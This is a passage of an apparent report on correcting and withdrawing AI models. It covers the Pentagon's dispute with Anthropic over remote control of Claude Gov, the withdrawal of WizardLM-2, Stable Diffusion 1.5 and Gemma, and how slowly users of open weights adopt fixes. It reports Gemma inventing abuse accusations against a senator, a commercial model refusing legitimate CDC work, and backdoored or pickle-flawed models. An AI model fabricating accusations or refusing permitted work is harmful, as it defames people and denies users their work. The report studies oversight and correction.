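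A suspension also applies to only one account, so other toymakers could keep using GPT-4o. Veltman notes that the robot pet Loona uses OpenAI's technology, and *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* reports that after the suspension, Amazon still sold several bears that their sellers claimed ran on OpenAI models. Those claims may be false, and some of the bears may have had better safeguards than Kumma. But OpenAI would have to find and assess each product separately. It says it monitors how developers use its API, yet it acted against FoloToy only after a consumer group had bought the toy and published its findings.

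### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

OpenAI could cut off FoloToy because its bears depended on a model OpenAI ran. Anthropic cannot cut off Claude this way on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department has used Claude Gov, models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

The extent of Anthropic's control over those copies became a legal question after a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

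In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, government lawyers warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military was crossing its red lines.

The department had specific reasons for this fear. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, cited the company's ability to alter a model's guardrails and weights. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that linked this to the capture of Venezuela's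 president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use. A military customer might still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions if the supplier could also switch the product off.

Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model on a secure government network. According to the brief, Anthropic can't log in to change a running model or see how the department uses Claude. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't push changes to it without the department's approval. Engineers with security clearances may work on a deployed model only if the department gives them access and oversees the work. Anthropic had also offered to state in the contract that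 it had no veto over operations.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying it was powerless, but the government largely stopped disputing this. On March 17, Michael wrote in a court declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes this shift and concludes that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access".

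### How a correction gets onto a closed network

The order also describes how a new version of Claude gets onto the Pentagon's systems:

1. Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one completely, since it can't patch a model like ordinary software.
2. Cloud companies and the department test the new model's security and evaluate its behavior. Testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of baseline models and people.
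3. The department decides whether to approve the model for operational use.

Anthropic only responds to the department's feedback and requests; it does not run or supervise the evaluation. If it discovers a fault in Claude Gov, it can train a model without the fault, but the old one stays in use until the department has tested and accepted the replacement. The department may also prefer the version it knows.

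Anthropic might not discover the fault. Claude Gov has a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme of repeated corrections requires someone to look at what the system has done, and on a classified network the department can do this but Anthropic can't. The department could rewrite instructions or stop using the model, but it would normally need Anthropic to retrain the model, and it may be unwilling to share classified examples of what went wrong.

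A case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention went more smoothly. In 2025 the agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Unlike the usual safety fix, this correction made the model refuse less. But the customer was willing to report the problem and wanted the change, and Anthropic needs both on a classified network too.

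Only the owner of a closed network can take a model copy on it out of use. In early March 2026, just after declaring Anthropic's products a threat to national security, the department ordered its own offices to remove them within 180 days. It needed nobody's permission to delete them, but the deadline was about as long as OpenAI's usual notice period for retiring a model. Anthropic argued that the delay showed there was no emergency. The delay may also show how hard it is to replace a model that people have built their work around, even for a customer that wants to remove it.

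### Is an update itself a form of interference?

The two courts disagreed about what Anthropic's lack of remote access means. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, and set aside the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system. By then the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. The court found no reason to suspect this and noted that many other vendors could also try to deliver a harmful update. The department had not explained why its own tests would miss one.

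On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. This law is broader and covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Good intentions made no difference because the law concerns what a company does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that to "manipulate" a product under the law requires subversion and deception, and that openly stated contract terms don't meet that standard.

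The second designation therefore remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, given how it has treated similar rulings (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

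Whatever the outcome, the majority identified a real difficulty. Training a model to stop helping with cyberattacks and training it to refuse a military task are technically the same kind of change. Whether the change is a correction or interference depends on who wanted the old behavior. If a developer can make such a change to a running copy overnight, the customer has to trust the developer not to make unwelcome ones. Cutting the developer's connection to the copy prevents sudden changes, but the customer still has to trust the developer, because a customer who never accepts a new version is left with an aging model and all its faults.

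Testing each version before it goes into use reduces the risk of an unwelcome change, because the customer can look for one and reject the update. But tests cover only a sample of situations, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out behavior that appears only under rare conditions, so a suspicious customer can always find a reason to doubt the result. This applies to every developer, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI also shapes its models' behavior when it trains new versions.

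Customers also have reason to worry about who else can use a developer's controls. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to some of its models on national security grounds, an order that Wallis (2026) criticized in *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*. Anthropic cut off access, and one of the models, Fable 5, came back on July 1, according to Anuma's *Fable 5 Is Back. The Gate Stayed* (2026). Customers can lose a hosted model this way even if they trust its developer completely. A foreign government, or a hospital that needs uninterrupted service, might reasonably pay for a copy that keeps running whatever happens to the developer, and Google already sells Gemini in this form.

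How much remote control a developer should have depends on what the copy is for. Few parents would object if a company fixed the model in a teddy bear overnight without asking them. An army has good reason to fear a sudden change during an operation, and may prefer a known fault that its staff have learned to work around. Closed copies probably make up a small share of use, so they would barely lower $R$, but some do work where a mistake could kill people. The developer has to persuade the customer to install a fix on these copies, which is hardest when the customer already suspects the developer of wanting to interfere.

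## Can a released open-weight model be taken back?

On a closed network, the developer knows who has the model and can ask them to replace it. Once a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, it usually can't find out who has them, though it can stop distributing copies. Microsoft withdrew a language model within hours of releasing it, and Runway withdrew an image generator almost two years after release, but other people kept both models available. Google left the weights of its Gemma models up for download and closed only one way of using them.

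### How weights spread

Developers usually publish weights in a repository, a page that holds a project's files, on a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing AI models. From the repository, the weights can spread to several other places:

- A local cache is a copy on the user's own disk. Programs that run models typically download the weights once and keep them, so they no longer need the repository.
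- A mirror is another repository with the same files, under a different user's name.
- A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely. This makes the file small enough for an ordinary computer, at some cost in quality.
- A commercial host is a company that loads the weights onto its own computers and sells access, so its customers never need the files.

If the developer deletes its repository, the copies in all these places stay as they are, but the deletion can temporarily break programs that rely on the repository. When Runway deleted its repository for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, some programs stopped working on computers without a cached copy because they looked up the model's settings at the old address. The problem affected even derivatives that other people had made and hosted elsewhere. Users got around it by pointing the program to a different copy.

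People also copy mirrors, so a model can keep spreading after the original is gone. A Hugging Face user created the mirror *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* by duplicating another user's copy on August 29, 2024, the day Runway deleted the original.

A site can recognize an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even under different names, but almost any change to a file changes its hash. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive made after Runway removed the original, offers one file with the same hash as the original and another that stores the weights less precisely. A search for the original's hash would miss the second file, although the two make nearly the same pictures.

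### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

On April 15, 2024, a team at Microsoft released two language models in its WizardLM-2 family, a large one called 8x22B, with 141 billion weights, and a small one called 7B. It promised a third, 70B, within days. The team had made 8x22B by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

Microsoft deleted the weights a few hours later. The team apologized to users through its Hugging Face account, WizardLM. It explained that it had not released a model for months and had overlooked the required toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces insults, threats and similar text. The team promised to finish the test quickly and release the models again.

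By then, several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The main re-upload, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, dates from April 16, the day after the release. Microsoft had published the weights under a license that lets anyone redistribute them. A user called MaziyarPanahi also uploaded compressed versions, in *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*.

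OctoAI, a commercial host, had just begun serving the 8x22B model when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model available under the name `mixtral-8x22b-finetuned` and noticed that the withdrawal had made people more eager to get it, because they presumed it was toxic.

OctoAI then had the testing company Vijil check whether it was. Vijil gave the model 9,900 prompts from a public benchmark, a model built to provoke bad answers, and human experts. Another model judged the replies. For comparison, Vijil ran the same test on the Mixtral model that Microsoft had started from and on Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a smaller model trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model passed in some of the nine categories.

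| Category | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B (base) | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| Profanity | 96.4 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Severe toxicity | 97.4 | 79.8 | 96.8 |
| Adversarial attacks | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all nine | 98.3 | 89.5 | 98.5 |

OctoAI's reported overall score of 92.9 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which would make WizardLM-2 clearly the best of the three models, is probably a mistake. The other two models' overall scores are simple averages of their category scores, and the same calculation gives 98.5 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. WizardLM-2 therefore did about as well as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a comparable model, and much better than its own base model. It did worse than both only on adversarial attacks, where it failed 2 of 50 prompts.

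If Microsoft's own test resembled Vijil's, the results would probably have given no reason to stop the release. OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to the model, and a toxicity test doesn't cover other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. But the withdrawal didn't make toxic output harder to get, because it removed Microsoft's copy of a fairly clean model while the much cruder base model stayed online.

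The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 also ended well only by luck. People copied the model before anyone outside Microsoft had tested it, and they would have copied a dangerous one just as fast.

The re-release seems never to have happened. Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, still listed the 70B model as "coming soon" in April 2026. The 70B is probably the only model in the family that Microsoft managed to withhold, because the team had not uploaded it yet.

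The other models remained easy to get for years. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) shows that a commercial host was still offering the re-upload in May 2026. In October, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* still advertised it at $0.62 per million tokens and called it Microsoft's "most advanced Wizard model". OpenRouter now notes that no host has served the model since November 18, 2026, two years and seven months after Microsoft withdrew it. This is most likely because few customers still wanted a model from 2024. The weights are still on Hugging Face, so a host could bring it back.

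### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from text. Its weights spread the same way a language model's do, but its fault was far more serious than anything Vijil looked for in WizardLM-2.

Runway, which had developed the underlying method with researchers at LMU Munich, released the model in October 2022. Another company, Stability AI, had provided the computing power. Stability AI at first asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. A member of Hugging Face's staff announced the dispute in a public thread, julien-c's *Legal issue(s)*, where one commenter joked about typing the download command while reading along.

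The fault came to light 14 months later in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study of LAION-5B, the huge index of online images that had supplied the training data. Thiel compared the images with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material and used classifiers to find further candidates, which outside organizations then checked. The search found many hundreds of known abuse images.

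LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline at once. Eight months later it published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The cleaned data can help only future models, because deleting an image from a dataset doesn't change weights already trained on it. Thiel therefore called for developers to withdraw the "tainted models" as well.

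Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. The timing suggests another reason, because David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still public. Harris and David Willner describe their inquiries in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model, and Runway didn't reply.

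Runway's wording may have made the withdrawal less effective. People who are told only that a model is old have no reason to avoid preserving it, and the archive with the hash-identical file lists testing old models among its purposes. Another mirror, on Hugging Face, was still up in August 2026. Its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes Runway's repository as "deprecated" and warns that LAION-5B contains "adult material", which badly understates what Thiel found.

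The model also stayed on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told Harris and Willner that it didn't know what data Runway had used and would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse. In September 2025, a year after the withdrawal, Hugging Face still had *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a copy Apple had converted for its own devices, and the commercial host DeepInfra still listed the model as *stable diffusion v1 5*.

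People who went to the old address could easily find a replacement. In 2025 a forum user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the missing page for a licensing problem and asked Hugging Face to restore access. Another user said the repository no longer existed and gave the address of a mirror with the same content.

### What Thorn thinks could still be done

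Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, found in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that offenders still used Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than any other base model after Runway removed it. They mostly used versions that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual images.

Thorn's main proposal is that the sites hosting models remove every model trained on abuse images, including the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and put a model back only after someone has rebuilt it without those images. Unlike Runway, a hosting site can delete other people's mirrors from its own pages. Thorn reports some success with the training data. When it told Hugging Face about a remaining copy of what appeared to be LAION-5B, the site followed its moderation process and disabled access.

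Companies told Thorn that they often don't know which models have the problem and lack the technology to detect abuse images at scale. Sites that make money from hosting models also have a reason not to remove them. Thorn therefore wants legislation as well as voluntary promises.

A model rebuilt with clean data could still make abuse images, because models can also learn to do this by combining adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. Thorn therefore advises developers not to train one model on both. Even then, hobbyists could add sexual images later. Thorn thinks that even if the original developers had followed every precaution, the effect would probably have been limited unless the hobbyists had done the same. It suggests that larger institutions publish carefully checked datasets to give hobbyists safer training data.

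This assessment is realistic, and it makes early action by the developer seem more valuable. By August 2024 the offenders hardly needed Runway's repository, because they were using derivatives that other people had made and shared. A withdrawal in the first weeks would have come before many of those derivatives existed.

### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

Gemma is a family of small open-weight language models from Google. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, confronted a Google representative named Erickson at a Senate hearing. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Gemma had made up news articles that falsely linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse allegations. She then found that when someone asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma made up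 links to articles about that too.

Erickson replied that language models are known to hallucinate, or make things up. Blackburn answered, "Shut it down," according to Capitol Releases. In a letter after the hearing, Blackburn asked Google to list the steps it would take to "remove the defamatory material from Gemma" and to stop the model from producing more.

The material about Blackburn would be hard to remove because the weights probably contained no false article that Google could find and delete. A small model with little information about a person still produces plausible answers to questions about them, and plausible answers about politicians and accusations often look like news reports. Google would have to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information, which would produce a new set of weights for people to download.

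On October 31, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. In posts quoted by VentureBeat, Google explained that AI Studio is a tool for developers, but other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions. Google had never intended Gemma for consumers or for "factual assistance". Developers could still use the model through an API and run the copies they had downloaded.

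In a second letter, on November 19, Blackburn (2025) argued that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, and that removing the model from AI Studio did not affect those applications. The model "has not been contained", she wrote. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that figure probably counts downloads rather than people, and one developer can download a model many times. In September, before the controversy, Ollama alone showed 16 million downloads of Gemma 3, the version Google later removed from AI Studio.

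She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, didn't invent accusations when asked the same question. To her, this proved that Google knew how to prevent the fault and had released Gemma without the safeguards. The comparison does show that Google can offer a product without this fault, but it doesn't prove that a model small enough for a phone could do as well. Gemini is much larger and runs on Google's computers, where Google can add filters and searches.

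The Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025) defends Google against Blackburn's charge that Gemma was biased against conservatives. It reports that the model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators, which is good evidence against the charge. It also argues that shutting Gemma down would protect nobody, because developers use it for tasks like customer service, where political knowledge doesn't matter.

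The test on Democrats weakens the charge of bias but makes the fault look more widespread, since the model may invent crimes for almost any politician. The point about customer service is stronger, because a false accusation does harm when somebody reads and believes it, and few people ask a shop's chatbot about a senator. AI Studio let people without technical skills ask Gemma such questions directly, so closing it may have prevented more of the harm than its share of Gemma's total use would suggest.

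Blackburn was nevertheless right about the copies. Because the downloaded copies would have kept working, Google couldn't have met her second letter's demand that it shut its models down completely until it could control them.

### When people know a removal is coming

Unlike Microsoft and Runway, which removed their models with little or no public warning, Civitai announced its removals in advance, and its users took advantage of the delay. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models that reproduce the likeness of real people. People had been using such models to make sexual images of women without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted the files.

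Users had begun organizing an archive on the chat service Discord when Civitai hinted at stricter rules earlier that month, and the announcement sped them up. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Some of the Discord channel's hundreds of members shared a program that uploaded models in batches.

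Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, so about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked. The archivists may have saved more on their own disks or on other sites, and they probably saved the most-used models first. Even so, tens of thousands of models disappeared from the site where most people would have looked for them.

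The copies were also harder to find. The archivists gave them dull names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face turned up nothing. Users had to know about a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new address. This hid the models from moderators, but also from casual users.

The episode suggests that a developer withdrawing open weights should not announce it in advance, because notice gives people time to save them. OpenAI can safely announce the shutdown of a hosted model months ahead, because its customers can't download the weights. But deleting an open model without warning also disrupts the work of people who were using it harmlessly, and some of them will respond by making mirrors.

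### How much harder it gets

Supporters of withdrawal can argue that it doesn't have to remove every copy, because fewer people will use a model that is harder to find. The best numbers for testing this come from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A user's list of models on Hugging Face, *stable*, showed 5.4 million monthly downloads from Runway's repository in early August 2024, and Harris and Willner reported over 6 million at the end of the month. The largest mirror, *SD v1.5* on Hugging Face, went up in early September. The table compares the two repositories.

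| Date | Repository | Downloads in the past month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | Runway's original | over 6 million | IEEE Spectrum |
| January 2025 | Largest mirror | 3.0 million | Hugging Face |
| April 2025 | Largest mirror | 3.8 million | Hugging Face |
| November 2025 | Largest mirror | 2.4 million | Hugging Face |

Within months, a mirror with one listed team member was getting about half the traffic of the original. Some of the original's other users surely went to other mirrors, at least one of which doesn't count its downloads. Others may have moved to newer image generators, as they would have done anyway. The drop in traffic therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the withdrawal worked.

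Download counts also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with how many people use a model. The same mirror offers a related model for editing parts of a picture, whose monthly downloads rose from about 560,000 in January 2025 to 3.3 million in April, then fell to 480,000 in November. Automated systems that download a model every time they start are a likelier explanation than a temporary surge in users, and they may account for much of the traffic to the main model too. When Runway deleted its repository, many such systems would have failed until somebody changed the address, so part of the drop may reflect abandoned software.

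There is even less sign that withdrawal put people off WizardLM-2. It had 308,300 downloads on Ollama by January 2025, according to Ollama's *wizardlm2:7b q5 1*, and 615,400 by April 2026. That is roughly 34,000 a month in the first nine months and 20,000 a month afterwards, a decline one would expect for any aging model. A user can install the small version with one short command, as easily as if Microsoft had never withdrawn it. The large version is less popular now, but Hugging Face still showed 9,808 downloads of the main re-upload in one month in mid-2026.

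The extra effort is also more likely to deter a student who finds a dead link in course notes than someone who sexually exploits children online. Thorn describes such offenders as highly driven and often technically skilled, and they will not give up because a page is missing. Withdrawal probably does more against casual misuse, such as schoolchildren making fake nude pictures of classmates. But these children mostly use ready-made apps whose operators keep their own copies of the weights, so stopping the children requires closing the apps.

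## Do users of downloaded models move to the corrected version?

A developer can't take back an open model but can publish a corrected version. People using the old weights benefit only if they hear about the new version and choose to switch. Many projects seem never to replace a model once it works, though nobody has directly measured how many users switch after a behavior fix.

### Why the new weights don't arrive by themselves

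Downloaded weights are just files, and usually nothing on the user's computer checks whether the developer has published better ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an update to open weights works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

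A program that loads a model from Hugging Face contains the name of a repository, such as `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1`. In May 2025, DeepSeek put an improved R1 in a new repository, `DeepSeek-R1-0528`. The old name still leads to the old weights, so users have to edit their code to get the new ones.

A developer can instead replace the files in the old repository. Programs that request the latest files then get the new weights the next time they check. But a program can pin a revision, which is one exact saved state of the repository. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) notes that Hugging Face recommends pinning as a security measure. Pinning protects users if someone tampers with the repository, but it also keeps fixes out. Ordinary software has the same problem. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* warns against both letting components go out of date and installing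 new releases the moment they appear.

Many people use compressed copies, often in a format called GGUF, that come from someone other than the developer. By August 2026, Hugging Face had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen had published only 54 of them. These figures come from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of a report by Hugging Face. Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, according to a passage from Hugging Face's report quoted by Constellation Research.

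A fix reaches these users only after somebody converts the new weights and uploads them, as Unsloth did with *DeepSeek R1 0528 GGUF*, and the user downloads the new conversion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that over one year an account that repackages models for the program LM Studio received 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. AI World notes that LM Studio users need to download a model only once. After that, they have no reason to return to the page where a new version might appear.

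Some users also don't know which model they have. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Only 31.4% of the software builders traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. Someone running a compressed copy of a fine-tuned model would have to go back two steps to learn that a fix to the original concerns them. The true share may be lower, because only about 5% of the software builders invited answered, and they probably care more about such things than most.

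Users who do hear about a new version may have good reasons to wait. As with hosted snapshots, new weights can break their prompts. The new version may also be worse at what a particular user needs. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528 Overview* describes the updated R1 as hallucinating less, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 70% to 87.5%. But its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 30.1 to 27.8, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. A user who mainly needs the model to recall facts might sensibly keep the old one, and can do so indefinitely because downloaded weights have no shutdown date.

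### How often projects replace a model

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied what software projects do with open models after adopting them. They compared successive releases of GitHub projects that load models from Hugging Face, 2,814 pairs in all, and recorded which models each new release added, removed or replaced. They did the same for software libraries, the ready-made code that programs rely on. A release line in the table is a series of successive releases of one project.

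| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Release lines that ever removed one | 8.2% | 35.5% |
| Release lines that ever swapped one for another | 5.1% | 7.3% |

Projects mostly add models and leave the old ones in place. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 1,263 were additions and only 44 were swaps.

The comparison with libraries is a little unfair because a typical project uses far more libraries than models, so any given release is more likely to change a library. Banyongrakkul and colleagues also counted a swap only when the code or its notes made the intention clear, so some swaps probably appear in their data as a separate removal and addition. But removals were also rare, and even if every one was really a swap, at most 13% of release lines ever replaced a model. The study covers popular, actively maintained projects, and neglected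 ones probably replace models even less often.

Developers gave a reason for 328 of the changes. Only four of these were a response to inconsistent or poor output. The most common reason was to add a new function. One project switched to a smaller speech recognition model to save disk space, and another switched because its old model required users to have an account and accept a license.

The method can't detect new weights that a developer uploads under an old name, so a few projects may have received fixes without any change to their code. These results suggest that when a developer releases a fix under a new name, as with R1-0528, most projects would keep using the old model.

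### Flagged models that people still use

Nguyen and colleagues studied models that already had a public warning. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face and publishes the results, and by January 2026 its database listed 16,977 models with a security flaw. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of these models. They then used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from them, as well as Spaces (applications that people run on the site) that use them.

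| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

There are three kinds of flaws. Most of the ones Nguyen and colleagues examined closely involve how a program opens the file. Some weights are stored in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Other models contain unsafe operations that run while the model runs, or a backdoor, a hidden change that produces chosen outputs when a particular trigger appears in the input.

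The main example is `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a small classifier that judges the feeling expressed in a text. It has a pickle flaw and has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Its name appears 594 times in 449 repositories, including that of Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Activepieces uses the classifier in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software, from the same code. People who install one may not know that the classifier is involved. Another 82 Spaces refer to the classifier, and people have fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

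This flaw should be much easier to fix than a behavioral one. The safer format, SafeTensors, can hold the same weights without instructions, so the model gives the same answers and users don't have to rewrite their prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs load the flagged models, using 1,156 non-test files from 817 repositories. They found no file that checked where a model came from or whether anyone had altered it. They found 553 places where a program loads a model in a way that could trigger that model's flaw. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no protection against a pickle flaw. In another 261, the function offered protection, but the developer had turned it off or not requested it. Some of the 261 may be safe in practice, because PyTorch, a widely used AI library, has blocked most code in pickle files by default since version 2.6.

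The PyTorch change also shows why these flaws are easier to correct than bad behavior. The program that opens the file is ordinary software, and an update to it can protect people who never replace the model, though it won't stop a model from flattering them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest going further, with a warning whenever someone downloads a flagged model through one of the few functions that most AI software shares.

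The study is weaker evidence that users ignore fixes than its totals suggest. A model's name in a repository doesn't prove that the program still runs or that its developer saw the warning. Some developers may have written their code before Protect AI flagged the model, and some flagged models may have no safe version to move to. The flagged model with the most references, 976, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run, so the real number of uses could well be higher.

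None of the flaws concerns what a model says in conversation, except perhaps a backdoor that changes its answers. Of the 289 models in the closer analysis, 237 had a file-opening flaw, 59 had an unsafe operation, and none had a backdoor. Users probably move away from models with behavioral faults even more slowly, because a scanner can find a dangerous file automatically, but nobody runs a comparable public scanner for sycophancy.

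### Downloads of old and new versions

Download figures allow a rough comparison between an old version and its replacement. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists total Hugging Face downloads for the most popular open language models as of May 23, 2026. The table shows four pairs from that list, with each model's average monthly downloads since its release.

| Model | Months since release | Total downloads | Average per month |
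|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 24.8 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12 | 8.8 million | 0.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 16.5 million | 1.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 14 | 5.2 million | 0.4 million |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 29 | 58.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 24 | 31.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Qwen3-4B | 13 | 46.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 10 | 44.5 million | 4.5 million |

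The R1 update is the closest of these to a behavior fix, because it reduced hallucination. The old version has nearly three times as many downloads as the new one. But R1 was world news when it came out in January 2025, and a large part of those downloads may date from the four months before the update existed. Without monthly figures for both versions, it's impossible to say how many R1 users switched.

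The other pairs are general upgrades. The older DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral versions had more downloads per month than their updates, while the newer Qwen model had more than its predecessor. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later and more capable model, almost matched V3's total downloads in about half a year. People evidently adopt new models when they want the new capabilities.

People who use open models through a commercial host seem to switch models faster than people who download them. In Lambert and Brand's data on the ten most used open models each month on the gateway OpenRouter, Meta's Llama models accounted for 37.4% of the text processed in January 2025, and by August no Llama model was in the top ten. Llama still gained 152 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, though Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems inflate such totals. OpenRouter's customers can switch by changing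 the model name in a request, while people who run their own copies have to download and test a large file.

Models can stay in heavy use for years when users don't have to switch. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models of any kind on Hugging Face from January to August 2026 came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. The list is weaker evidence about chatbots, because small, specialized models dominate it. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns text into numbers so that a search engine can compare passages, and if it does that well, its users have little reason to replace it.

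### Log4j, a flaw with better records

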